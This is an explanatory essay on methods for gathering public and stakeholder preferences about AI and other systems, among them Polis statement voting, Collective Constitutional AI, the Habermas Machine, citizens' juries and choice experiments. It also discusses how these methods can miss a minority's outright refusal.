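Fitting a model to one set of answers assumes that people would give similar answers a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, in a changed order to make the repetition less noticeable. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated cases.

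When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, people almost never changed their answer. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, people gave whichever answer they chose more often only 86% to 88% of the time, on a measure where the lowest possible score is 50%. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer on the answers that differed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for fitting a model, since close calls are also the most informative about a person's weights. Software can save time by choosing each new question based on earlier answers, but *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the benefit depends on the model's assumptions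 and on how much people's answers vary.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, surprisingly close to the 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models of simulated people who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89% of pairs. The real participants were less consistent than the simulated ones.

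A group result can be steadier than the individual answers behind it. In the 100-person example, residents prefer no system to the full one by 55 to 45. If 14% of the people on each side switched on a second ballot, the result would be about 54 to 46. Switching matters more in a close vote or a small panel, or if people tend to switch in one direction, for example after reading about an attack by elephants. Hunters who could be arrested because of a photograph may well have firmer views than the participants in the kidney studies, who had nothing at stake.

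Some changes of mind are improvements. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Four changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. One of the food-donation volunteers had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided when writing her rules that size should not matter. Averaging all her answers would give weight to a view she had rejected. A team can repeat a few questions on another day and ask anyone whose answer has changed which one they stand by.

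### Whether the models match how people reason

A model can predict someone's choices well without matching how they make them. Half of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed treated some attributes in ways that a weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A weighted sum gives every extra dependent the same value, so it would favour a patient with three children over a patient with one, even though these people saw no difference. Others counted how many attributes favoured each patient.

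*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two-stage models to capture such habits. The first stage learns how a person simplifies each attribute, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some". The second combines the simplified attributes into a choice. On kidney decisions, these models predicted people's answers at least as well as earlier models. This accuracy doesn't prove that people reason this way, since different rules can lead to the same choices. But a person can read the learned rules and object to them, which is much harder with a neural network.

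The difference matters most for designs unlike any that people have judged. Suppose a villager objects to the pictures leaving the district at all, and doesn't care whether one outside agency sees them or five. A weighted sum fitted to her answers might predict that cutting the agencies from five to one would nearly satisfy her. A team relying on this prediction would make a concession that doesn't matter to her.

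The form of the questions can also affect which values people express. When one manager at 412 Food Rescue chose between pairs of recipients, she focused on travel time because the choices reminded her of daily operations. When she wrote general rules, she gave more weight to poverty and income. She eventually chose the model fitted to her pairwise answers, since travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

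Lee and colleagues let participants settle such conflicts themselves. They showed each person graphs of both models and went through with them every test question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the person's answer. One man from a recipient organisation chose the rules he had written, which matched 76% of his answers, over the fitted model, which matched 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case choices.

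## Voting on statements and AI-assisted mediation

Some newer methods let people add options missing from a ballot, which everyone else then votes on. Others use a language model to draft statements from what people say in their own words. These methods are mostly designed to find common ground. Looking for common ground helps a team set conditions for a system, but it can make it harder to notice that some people don't want the system at all.

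### How Polis works

Polis is open-source software for online consultations. The organiser writes a prompt, such as "How should people and elephants live together here?", and supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own for others to vote on, but they can't reply to each other. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that leaving out replies makes it harder for anyone to take the conversation off topic.

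The software then sorts participants into opinion groups:

1. It builds a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills in the average vote on it.
2. It leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes.
3. It places the rest on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
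4. It divides the map into between two and five clusters, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct.

Nobody has to state a job or a political party, so the groups can reveal a division that the organisers didn't expect.

### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis ranks statements by a score called group-aware consensus. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

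> (1 + number who agree) ÷ (2 + number who vote)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. Adding 1 to the votes in favour and 2 to the total keeps the estimate close to one half when a statement has few votes. After a single vote in favour, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 100%.

Suppose 100 villagers fall into a group A of 80 people and a group B of 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

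| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cameras should watch the forest paths" | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| "Any footage should be deleted within a week" | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 49/82 × 13/22 ≈ 0.35 |

The first statement wins on a simple count, but the second wins on the score because multiplying penalises a statement that one group dislikes, however popular it is with the other. The most useful finding for the team is the gap between 90% support for cameras in group A and 20% in group B, because it shows what the groups disagree about. Ranking by score moves the camera statement down the list, where a reader may never reach it.

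A low score doesn't necessarily mean the groups disagree with each other either. If 36 of the 80 and 9 of the 20 agreed with a third statement, it would score about 0.21, almost the same as the one about cameras, even though the agreement rate would be 45% in both groups. The score also counts a pass as a disagreement and doesn't measure how much people care. Small and colleagues hoped to let participants mark a statement as important to them.

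The winning statement is also easy to misread, since some of the 60 people who endorsed it may still want no cameras. All three hunters among these 100 villagers could be among the eight people in group B who didn't agree. The software protects only the groups it finds, and a group of three is probably too small for it to find.

Remesh, a similar platform, usually has the organisers define the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. It scores each statement by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least, so the two statements would get 20% and 60%. If the elephant team defined hunters as a group, no statement could score higher than its approval rate among hunters. But the team would have to know who hunts, and hunters have good reason not to tell them.

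### How the software and the organiser shape the result

Reports on Polis conversations often begin with the number of opinion groups, but that number depends partly on how the software calculates it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations and found that about three-quarters of those with a reported number had two groups, the fewest the software can choose. The software updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous grouping. When Gelauff instead calculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number was the same in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither method necessarily gives the right number, so a team should be wary of concluding from a two-group result that a community is divided in two.

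The score depends on that grouping. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) tested the score on data from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters could approve as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. François Bayrou, a centrist with broad support, had 47% approval but came 11th on the Polis score because of how the software clustered the voters. Blair and colleagues propose measures that use many groupings. To score a statement, they split people by whether they approve each of the other statements, check how well the scored statement does on both sides of each split, and average the results.

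Their measures were also more reliable when votes were missing, as most are on Polis, where people typically cast only about 15% of the possible votes. When Blair and colleagues hid most of the French votes to imitate Polis, the Polis ranking became unreliable, and at low voting rates it even tended to reverse the ranking from the full data. A better score would therefore give a team a more trustworthy list of agreements, but the team would still learn only what people agree on.

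Votes are missing partly because participants stop after a few minutes, so the order of the statements matters. Polis's formula for choosing the next statement gives more weight to those that people have agreed with. After ten votes, the estimated agreement is 11/12 for a statement that everyone accepted and 1/12 for one that everyone rejected. The formula squares this estimate, so Gelauff calculates that the popular statement gets 121 times the priority if they are otherwise equal. If ten townspeople vote down "We should have no cameras", the hunters who arrive later may never see it. The formula partly makes up for this by favouring statements that separate the groups. According to Gelauff, the formula was not in force from March 2025 to July 2026, when a software error gave all statements equal priority.

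Organisers also influence the result. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements per conversation and can reject participants' submissions. In the median conversation with a long, open-ended list of statements, they rejected 30% of submissions. Participants don't find out whether the organisers accepted their statements, so a villager whose objection never appeared couldn't tell whether the organisers had removed it or other people had ignored it.

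### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was part of vTaiwan, a public process for drafting regulations that civic technologists helped set up after Taiwan's Sunflower Movement protests. In 2015 its facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public to discuss how Uber should operate in Taiwan. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repeated statements, and the software left out people who had cast too few votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

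Participants divided into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. Small and colleagues report that both groups still agreed on several things, including that drivers should have liability insurance and that the government should improve taxi services while dealing with Uber. Agreement also depended on wording. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they accepted that taxi services could improve. A survey with fixed questions might have included only the statement about manners and missed this agreement.

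Some of the agreement was shallow. Both groups wanted fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. The agreement on insurance was more useful because a regulator could write it into a rule. Polis was only one stage of vTaiwan, which continued with face-to-face discussion before any change in the law, so people had a chance to find out what the others meant by "fair". Since Uber was already operating, the government most needed the process to produce conditions for its operation.

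### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write rules for a language model. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the prompt for participants as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

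For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They included only people who had already read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers supplied 21 opening statements, some deliberately opposed, such as putting the common good before individual rights and putting individual liberty before collective welfare. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports.

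The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and kept those with the highest scores. They set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each to pass. The median score was 0.70, so at least half of the statements failed. Huang and colleagues published examples of the rejected statements along with the voting data, but did not use the disputed statements to train the model. The researchers also merged duplicates and reworded each statement as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

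About half of the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and it did about as well in language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

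*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The score partly answers this objection by preventing the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it doesn't help a minority spread across both groups. If 10% of each group strongly opposed a principle and the rest agreed, it would score about 0.81 and enter the constitution.

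Participants also had no way to reject the chatbot. The moderators removed proposals that couldn't be implemented through a constitution, such as having the AI report illegal activity. "Don't build this" would have been removed for the same reason, since it can't be turned into an instruction for choosing between two answers. Excluding such proposals was reasonable in an experiment on writing rules for a model, but the 0.723 cut-off doesn't show how many participants wanted the model to exist.

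### A list that represents people who disagree

*Generative Social Choice* describes a method that produces several statements representing different people, instead of one list of agreements. Participants write their views in their own words. A language model drafts statements from these views and predicts how well each participant would say a statement represents them.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 villagers, with each statement representing 20 people. The software looks for the statement and the group of 20 that make the lowest rating within the group as high as possible. It assigns the statement to that group, then repeats the search among the remaining villagers until everyone has a statement.

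The result comes with a guarantee similar to justified representation. If any 20 villagers would all give a statement a certain rating, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that she rates at least as highly. So if 20 people, a fifth of the village, feel that "We want no cameras" represents them perfectly, at least one of them must get a statement that she feels represents her perfectly. The list would therefore probably include an outright refusal. Three hunters would again be too few for the guarantee to apply.

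The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly, which no real model does, so the researchers also tested the approach with people. In a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt that a list of five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". Gelauff describes a separate randomised trial from 2024 in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by one from Polis. These ratings measure whether people recognise their views in the summary, not whether anyone acted on those views.

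### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups whose members write to the system instead of talking to each other:

1. Each member writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them.
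3. The Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons, combines the predicted rankings to pick the most promising drafts.
4. Members rank those drafts and criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and members vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In 56% of comparisons, participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Analysis of the texts suggested that the successful statements included dissenting views while still respecting the majority.

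The criticism round matters most for people in the minority, because they can point out what the draft left out. But the system still has to produce a single statement that the group will endorse. Suppose four villagers want cameras and a hunter doesn't. A draft might read, "The district should protect crops and livelihoods, and any monitoring should respect local people." All five could endorse it, but the team would learn less from it than from the hunter's original opinion.

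Language models can also report agreement that never happened. Singh's bachelor's thesis, *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation* (2026), tested whether small open models could find values, conflicts and points of agreement in transcripts. While she was developing the instructions, the model she used frequently listed points of agreement that only one speaker had endorsed. In the first round, only about 17% of the agreements the software found matched those that human readers had identified. The strongest current models would probably do much better, and the two human readers often disagreed with each other. The mistake is still worth checking for because the wording of a false agreement can be as fluent as that of a real one.

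### When the decision goes against people

An AI system can also help people accept a decision they opposed. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested this in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) with 181 US crowdworkers who voted on three workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage. About half first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, explored a chart that placed each interviewed person by their predicted support for the policy. They could click on people to read and hear their stories, and had to look at three people with different views. The researchers then told every participant that the decision had gone against them.

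People who saw the chart trusted the decision more (by about 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood it better (by 0.77). The chart had no meaningful effect on whether they supported the policies. Among people who had given an interview, it raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted more negatively when they lost.

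This is encouraging if the decision was fair, but the researchers had invented the results and chosen the profiles on the chart so that average support would match them. The participants therefore came to trust a majority that the researchers had arranged. A developer could use the same technique to make hunters more willing to accept cameras without listening to them, then report their greater trust as support. A separate question about the policy can rule this out where the survey answers can't, and Fulay and colleagues asked one.

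### Can a search for common ground conceal a refusal?

Voting on short statements lets organisers include thousands of people, but it removes most of the conversation in which someone might explain why they reject a system. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes this as trading richness for scale, and suggests that language models could restore some of the richness by talking with each participant. The risk of overlooking a refusal is greatest when organisers publish only what people agreed on. Someone who rejects a system may still endorse several of its safeguards in case it goes ahead, and those safeguards will appear near the top of the list, with her objection near the bottom.

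Polis's makers have a good answer to part of this criticism. Their 2021 paper describes a report that shows which statements distinguish each group and which unite them, and they designed the consensus score to respect minority dissent. *Opinion Groups*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, adds that the groups help participants understand where people who think differently stand. A team that reads the whole report should therefore notice a large group's refusal. It is less likely to notice the refusal of a small group that never gets its own cluster, or an objection that the moderators removed.

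The developers of the AI tools also recognise the danger. Fulay and colleagues warn that premature consensus can silence disagreement, and they built their chart to show the full range of views. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude on tasks such as sorting statements by topic and writing summaries. They consider sorting by topic the safest use and predicting people's votes among the riskiest, and they want participants or trained staff to check what the model writes. Such checks would catch a false claim that the hunters agree, but would be less likely to catch a true but vague statement that the hunters accept because it avoids the question.

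The simplest remedy is to put the refusal to a vote. Polis's makers advise against using a yes-or-no question as the prompt, since it narrows the conversation, but an organiser can still include "The district should not use cameras to watch for hunting" among the opening statements. Polis also lets organisers give those statements priority, so that nearly everyone sees them. The team could then publish the votes on that statement next to the list of agreements, even if it scores low. They would need to count the hunters' votes separately, perhaps through the hunters' panel, so that nobody has to admit online that they hunt.

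The wording of the conditions needs similar care. People who want cameras and people who don't will both agree with "Any footage should be deleted within a week." Only people whom that condition would satisfy will agree with "I would accept cameras if the footage were deleted within a week." A hunter who agrees with the first statement but disagrees with the second has told the team that deleting the footage wouldn't make him accept cameras.

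## How the methods compare

Most research on these methods tests one at a time, so it is hard to tell how much the answers depend on the method. A few studies have used two methods to ask the same question, but the most thorough comparison is about surgery rather than AI.

### A jury and a survey on the same question

Researchers in Australia wanted to know who should get priority for bariatric (weight-loss) surgery. They used a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between two invented cases. The patients in each pair could differ on seven criteria, including how severe their obesity was, whether it had caused other illnesses, and whether they had kept to a diet and exercise plan. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much each criterion mattered to people.

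A sample of 1,994 adults from the general public answered the survey once. Another 28 people answered it before and after serving on a citizens' jury, which lasted three days in Brisbane and one day in Adelaide. The 21 controls, mostly volunteers whom the organisers had not picked for the Brisbane jury, answered it twice without serving on a jury.

Deliberation hardly changed which criteria mattered. Before the juries met, the jurors' ranking matched the public's, with commitment to diet and exercise first, very severe obesity second and existing illnesses third. Afterwards the jurors swapped the last two. But the controls, who didn't attend a jury, swapped the same two criteria in the opposite direction, so deliberation may not explain the jurors' change.

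Individual jurors' answers changed more than the group ranking did. On average, jurors made the same choice in both surveys for 12.5 of 18 pairs, compared with 14.4 for the controls. Each survey also repeated one pair to check for consistency. In the survey after the jury, 17 of the 28 jurors chose the same patient both times this pair appeared, compared with 19 of the 21 controls. The jurors may have been tired or come to see the choice as close. Even so, their answers as a whole fitted a single set of weights better than before, while the controls' answers fitted worse.

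The Brisbane jury also made a recommendation that the survey could not have captured. It reluctantly allowed age as a criterion, but only for the short term, in case the health service could not cope with initial demand, and it wanted the criteria reviewed after five years. In the survey, age had no detectable effect on any group's choices.

These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Even a random sample of 28 people has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points on a question that splits them evenly, compared with about 2 points for 1,994 people. The jurors were not a random sample, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the jury or the control group. The jurors had filled in the survey before they met, so its seven criteria may have shaped their discussion. The two juries also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the survey. The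 study is reasonable evidence that a jury need not overturn the public's priorities, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

The topic also affects whether discussion changes people's views. In earlier research on health care, some people wanted to give smokers and heavy drinkers lower priority, then changed their minds after discussion. Using cameras to catch hunters is probably closer to that question than to ranking patients who would all benefit from an operation.

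### Comparisons involving AI

No study of an AI system seems to have compared a jury with a choice experiment in this way, although research on sharing health data may include such a comparison. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest large study, a deliberative poll. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a weekend of discussion. They rated 36 proposals about chatbots from 0 to 10 before and after it. A control group of 1,108 people rated the same proposals twice without the discussion.

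To isolate the effect of the discussion, the researchers subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. Across 36 proposals in four countries, 30 of the 144 results were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. The largest shift, about 1.1 points, was among Brazilians, who became less willing to let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them.

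Without the control group, at least one change in opinion could have been wrongly credited entirely to the discussion. Germans who took part in the discussion lowered their rating of chatbots that are as humanlike as possible, even if users don't know they're talking to a chatbot, by 0.69 points. Germans who only answered the surveys lowered theirs by 0.50, so most of the change would probably have happened anyway. The comparison is imperfect, since only 39% of the people invited to the discussion took part, and the two German groups differed on 13 of the 36 proposals before it began.

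An AI system can also stand in for the other people in a discussion. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment in which over 4,000 Americans each talked with one of six AI models about a topic from an earlier deliberative poll, while a control group talked with a model about travel. Opinions tended to change in the same direction as they had in the polls. This could be a cheap way to help people think before a vote, but people who talk only to a model don't hear directly from stakeholders with different interests.

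Smaller studies in Montréal show that the format of a question affects the answer. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, had 12 residents rate pictures of streets on criteria such as accessibility and inclusivity, first alone and then in three groups. The group ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones, because people noticed new details in the pictures and reinterpreted the criteria as they talked. Averaging private scores therefore measures something different from asking a group for a joint score.

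In another exercise, residents compared images from two versions of an AI image generator, one of them trained on local people's preferences. They preferred the trained version in 700 of 2,100 comparisons, preferred the original in 300, and chose "neutral" in 1,100. Leaving out the neutral answers would raise the trained version's share from a third to 70%. Residents were more likely to choose "neutral" when the images looked alike or when the criterion depended on something the image didn't show. A ballot about cameras also needs a neutral option, because a villager who can't judge from a sketch should not have to choose a side.

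### Strengths and blind spots

The table compares the four methods as organisers usually run them. A careful team can improve most of the entries.

| | Deliberative forums | Affected-people panels | Computed preferences | Statement voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is heard** | A cross-section of the public, with few or no seats for small groups | People the system would affect, or their advocates, if organisers can find them | Anyone the team can survey | Whoever joins in, or a recruited sample |
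| **Depth of reasons** | High, after hearing evidence | High, especially about daily life | Low: weights or rankings without reasons | Low: short statements and no replies |
| **Scale** | Often 12 to 40 people, or several hundred in a deliberative poll | A handful per panel | Thousands | Thousands |
| **Cost and time** | Days of each person's time, plus facilitators and witnesses | About 80 staff hours per panel | Little per person, but specialists must design and test the model | A few minutes per person, plus moderation |
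| **Repeatability** | Low: new jurors or witnesses may change the result | Low: new members may raise other problems | High for large groups, lower for one person's close calls | Moderate: groups and scores depend on the software and missing votes |
| **Easiest way to manipulate it** | Narrow the question or choose friendly witnesses | Choose agreeable members or soften the memo | Choose the options, attributes or aggregation rule | Choose the opening statements or reject awkward ones |
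| **Can it record a refusal?** | Yes, if the question allows it and the report includes dissent | Yes, with reasons, but not how many people share it | Only if people can reject every design | Only if a statement expresses it and enough people see it |
| **Conflict it tends to miss** | A small minority against everyone else | One affected group against another, when panels meet separately | People who use the same word for different values | A small group's objection, or a dispute behind vague wording |

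Forums are hard to enlarge because every new participant brings another point of view for the rest to consider. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* says discussion tends to slow to a stop as numbers grow. Chang and colleagues' forum avoided this by splitting people into small groups, but taking part was still demanding. According to Democracy Technologies, participants received a 50-page information pack and attended sessions of about three hours.

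Surveys have the opposite problem. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) reports that women on average rated values for responsible AI as more important than men did. The survey could not show why, whether the groups understood the values differently, or whether they would have added others. In the elephant district, a random survey of 2,000 of the 10,000 adults would include about 60 hunters. That is enough to estimate how many hunters reject the cameras, if they are willing to say that they hunt, but their answers would not show what they object to.

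Using two methods helps most when they miss different things. A jury and an online vote could both leave out the hunters, and their agreement would give the team false confidence. A hunters' panel and a survey are a better pair, because the panel can explain an objection and the survey can estimate how common it is.

### Examining preferences or counting them

The choice between these methods reflects an older dispute in political theory. Deliberative theorists hold that people should examine their preferences before anyone counts them. A preference may be selfish or rest on a factual mistake, and adding it to thousands of others won't correct it. In 1986 the philosopher Jon Elster summarised the most hopeful version of this view, which is that rational discussion would tend to make everyone's preferences the same, so there would be no need to count them. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation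 and Social Choice*, considers this unrealistic because very few organisations decide everything by consensus.

Social choice theorists are more concerned with the disagreement that remains after discussion. Without an explicit rule for turning that disagreement into a decision, whoever writes the summary has the power to decide. The people running participatory AI projects already have much of this power. Interviewees told Delgado and colleagues that project owners often decide whether participants have to reach a consensus at all.

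Even when people vote honestly, the chair can decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes if majority preferences form a cycle. For example, majorities might prefer full cameras to limited ones, limited ones to none, and none to full. If the chair puts full against limited and then the winner against none, the district gets no cameras. Starting with limited against none produces the full system, and starting with none against full produces the limited one. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that results like these undermine the idea of a coherent "will of the people".

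This problem can't arise when there are only two options, such as building and not building. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when votes shift towards an option. A stop condition based on the hunters' answer deliberately breaks two of these conditions, because it gives hunters more power than other voters and makes a "no" count for more than a "yes". List also notes that majority rule produces the most satisfaction only if everyone has an equal stake. A hunter who could be arrested has more at stake than a townsperson who will never walk past a camera.

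Discussion can also weaken one advantage of voting. Suppose 25 jurors each have a 60% chance of being right about whether the elephant herd is growing. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. Discussion may make each juror better informed, but if they all end up trusting the same witness, the majority is only as reliable as that witness.

### More structure without more agreement

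Many theorists now favour talking first and voting afterwards. One argument is that discussion can help people agree on what they disagree about. For instance, they might come to see a choice of power stations as a trade-off between cost and pollution, with coal at one end of a line, wind at the other and gas in between. If people like an option less the further it is from their favourite along that line, their rankings are single-peaked, which is Black's condition for ruling out majority cycles.

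List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion has this effect, using nine deliberative polls on thirteen issues. For each issue, they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single ordering of the options. The share rose by about 10 percentage points on average. In New Haven, Connecticut, where participants discussed how towns should share tax revenue, it rose from 52% to 80%.

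After discussion, agreement on which option was best rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. In one Texas poll about electricity, the largest share of first choices for any option fell from 72% to 35%, yet the share of rankings that fitted a common ordering of the options along a line rose from 37% to 50%.

The effect was larger among people who did well on factual questions afterwards (15 points, compared with 5 for the rest), which suggests that learning contributed to it. The three issues that had already received the most public attention, including the future of the British monarchy, showed no gain on average. A district that has argued about elephants for years may therefore gain little structure from another weekend of discussion.

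Critics object that getting people to accept one description of a dispute is demanding and leaves little room for different outlooks. The elephant jury could agree that the question is how much privacy to give up for how much maize, and its rankings would then fit on a single line from no cameras to full coverage. But the old hunter who objects to outsiders policing the forest could not express that objection on the line. In reply to a related objection, List says that weaker kinds of structure than a single line also prevent cycles, and that cycles seem to be rare in practice. Both points support voting, but they also make preventing cycles a weaker reason to hold a discussion, and learning why people refuse is a better one.

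### Combining the methods in a small project

In a small project such as the elephant cameras, the team can reach most of the people at risk directly and may not need a jury. A workable order is:

1. **Write down the question, the stop conditions and the aggregation rule.** Everyone can then tell if the team changes them after seeing the results.
2. **Hold separate panels of hunters, farmers and people who gather firewood.** The panels come before any vote because residents can't vote for an option that the team has never heard of.
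3. **Take each panel's unsigned comments to the others.** The farmers and hunters can then answer each other without having to meet.
4. **Give every hunter and farmer, and a sample of other residents, a secret ballot.** It should include "no cameras" and let people mark any option as unacceptable or say that they can't choose. A few panel members can't decide for 300 hunters, but they could hand out the hunters' ballots so that the team never needs a list of names.
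5. **Show the panels the results and the draft decision before publishing either.** They are the people most likely to notice if the summary has turned a refusal into a condition.

### Combining the methods in a large project

A system for a whole city, such as software that shares out electricity during shortages, affects too many people for panels and a ballot to be enough. The team still needs to write down its question and rules at the start. It could then proceed as follows:

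1. **Begin with panels of the people most at risk,** such as those who rely on medical equipment at home. Their objections can then shape every later step.
2. **Open a vote on statements to all residents.** The opening statements should include the panels' objections and a plain refusal. This step can reveal divisions that the organisers didn't expect. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) adds a useful detail: participants rated proposals from other lay people separately for agreement and for priority. Many residents may agree with a safeguard that few of them consider important.
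3. **Hold a citizens' jury, with panel members among the witnesses.** Someone has to weigh the groups' claims against each other, which neither separate panels nor short statements can do. The jury should say whether the city should build the system at all, and which criteria matter if it does.
4. **Run a choice experiment with a large sample,** including extra people from the groups most at risk. A jury can't estimate how common its views are. Using only the criteria that the jury considered important keeps the survey short and reduces the number of people it needs. Respondents should be able to reject every version.
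5. **Bring the jury back to discuss the survey.** If the public disagrees with the jury, the jurors can explain whether they learned something that most people don't know or were simply won over by a persuasive witness.

The last three steps follow an order that the Australian researchers suggested for contentious questions. They also concluded that combining methods would have added little in their case, because the juries and the survey produced similar priorities. A city that has already decided whether to build, and only needs to rank criteria that everyone accepts, could reasonably save money by running only the survey.

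## Telling irreconcilable differences from ones that can be settled

Even when a team runs every method well, some people may still object. An irreconcilable difference is a disagreement that remains after the team has shared the facts, cleared up misunderstandings and tried acceptable redesigns. A stakeholder's yes-or-no answer can't show whether a disagreement is irreconcilable. That judgement is always provisional because it depends on what the team has tried so far.

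### Six sources of disagreement

Opposition to a system can come from any of six sources, and one person's objection often has several.

| Source | How to recognise it | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | People describe different systems when asked to explain the proposal in their own words | Correct the description, show a mock-up and ask again |
| Disputed facts | The objector can name a finding that would change her mind | Agree who will measure it and what result would count, then measure it |
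| Who gains and loses | Objections cluster among the people who would bear the costs | Move the burden, share the benefits or pay compensation |
| Different weights on shared values | Each side accepts the other's concern as legitimate but gives it less weight | Look for a design that serves both values better, then compromise or vote |
| Protected values | The objection stays the same however large the benefit or small the harm | Look for an option that doesn't violate the value |
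| Distrust of the organisation | The objector would accept the same system from someone else | Hand control to a body the objector trusts, or make the promises enforceable |

Misunderstandings are usually the easiest to clear up. Many residents in the UK dialogue, for example, had assumed that all AI works like ChatGPT. But organisers can easily treat every objection as a misunderstanding, so they need to check whether people still object after hearing an accurate description of the system. They should check support in the same way, since a villager might favour the cameras only because she thinks they photograph nothing but elephants.

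People find it harder to agree on facts when they dislike what seems to follow from them. *Key Insight*, a post from the Cultural Cognition Project, describes a study in the United States and Britain in which people disagreed less about climate evidence once they knew geoengineering was a possible response. Hunters may similarly doubt a count of the herd if the team presents it as a reason for cameras. They might take the count more seriously if the team also presented fences and payments for lost crops as options.

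People who share values but weigh them differently can bargain. For example, a farmer and a ranger who both care about privacy and about maize can negotiate how many weeks to store the footage. Compensation can also settle a conflict over who gains and who loses, but it may insult someone whose objection is moral. The team should therefore find out whether an objection is moral before it offers money.

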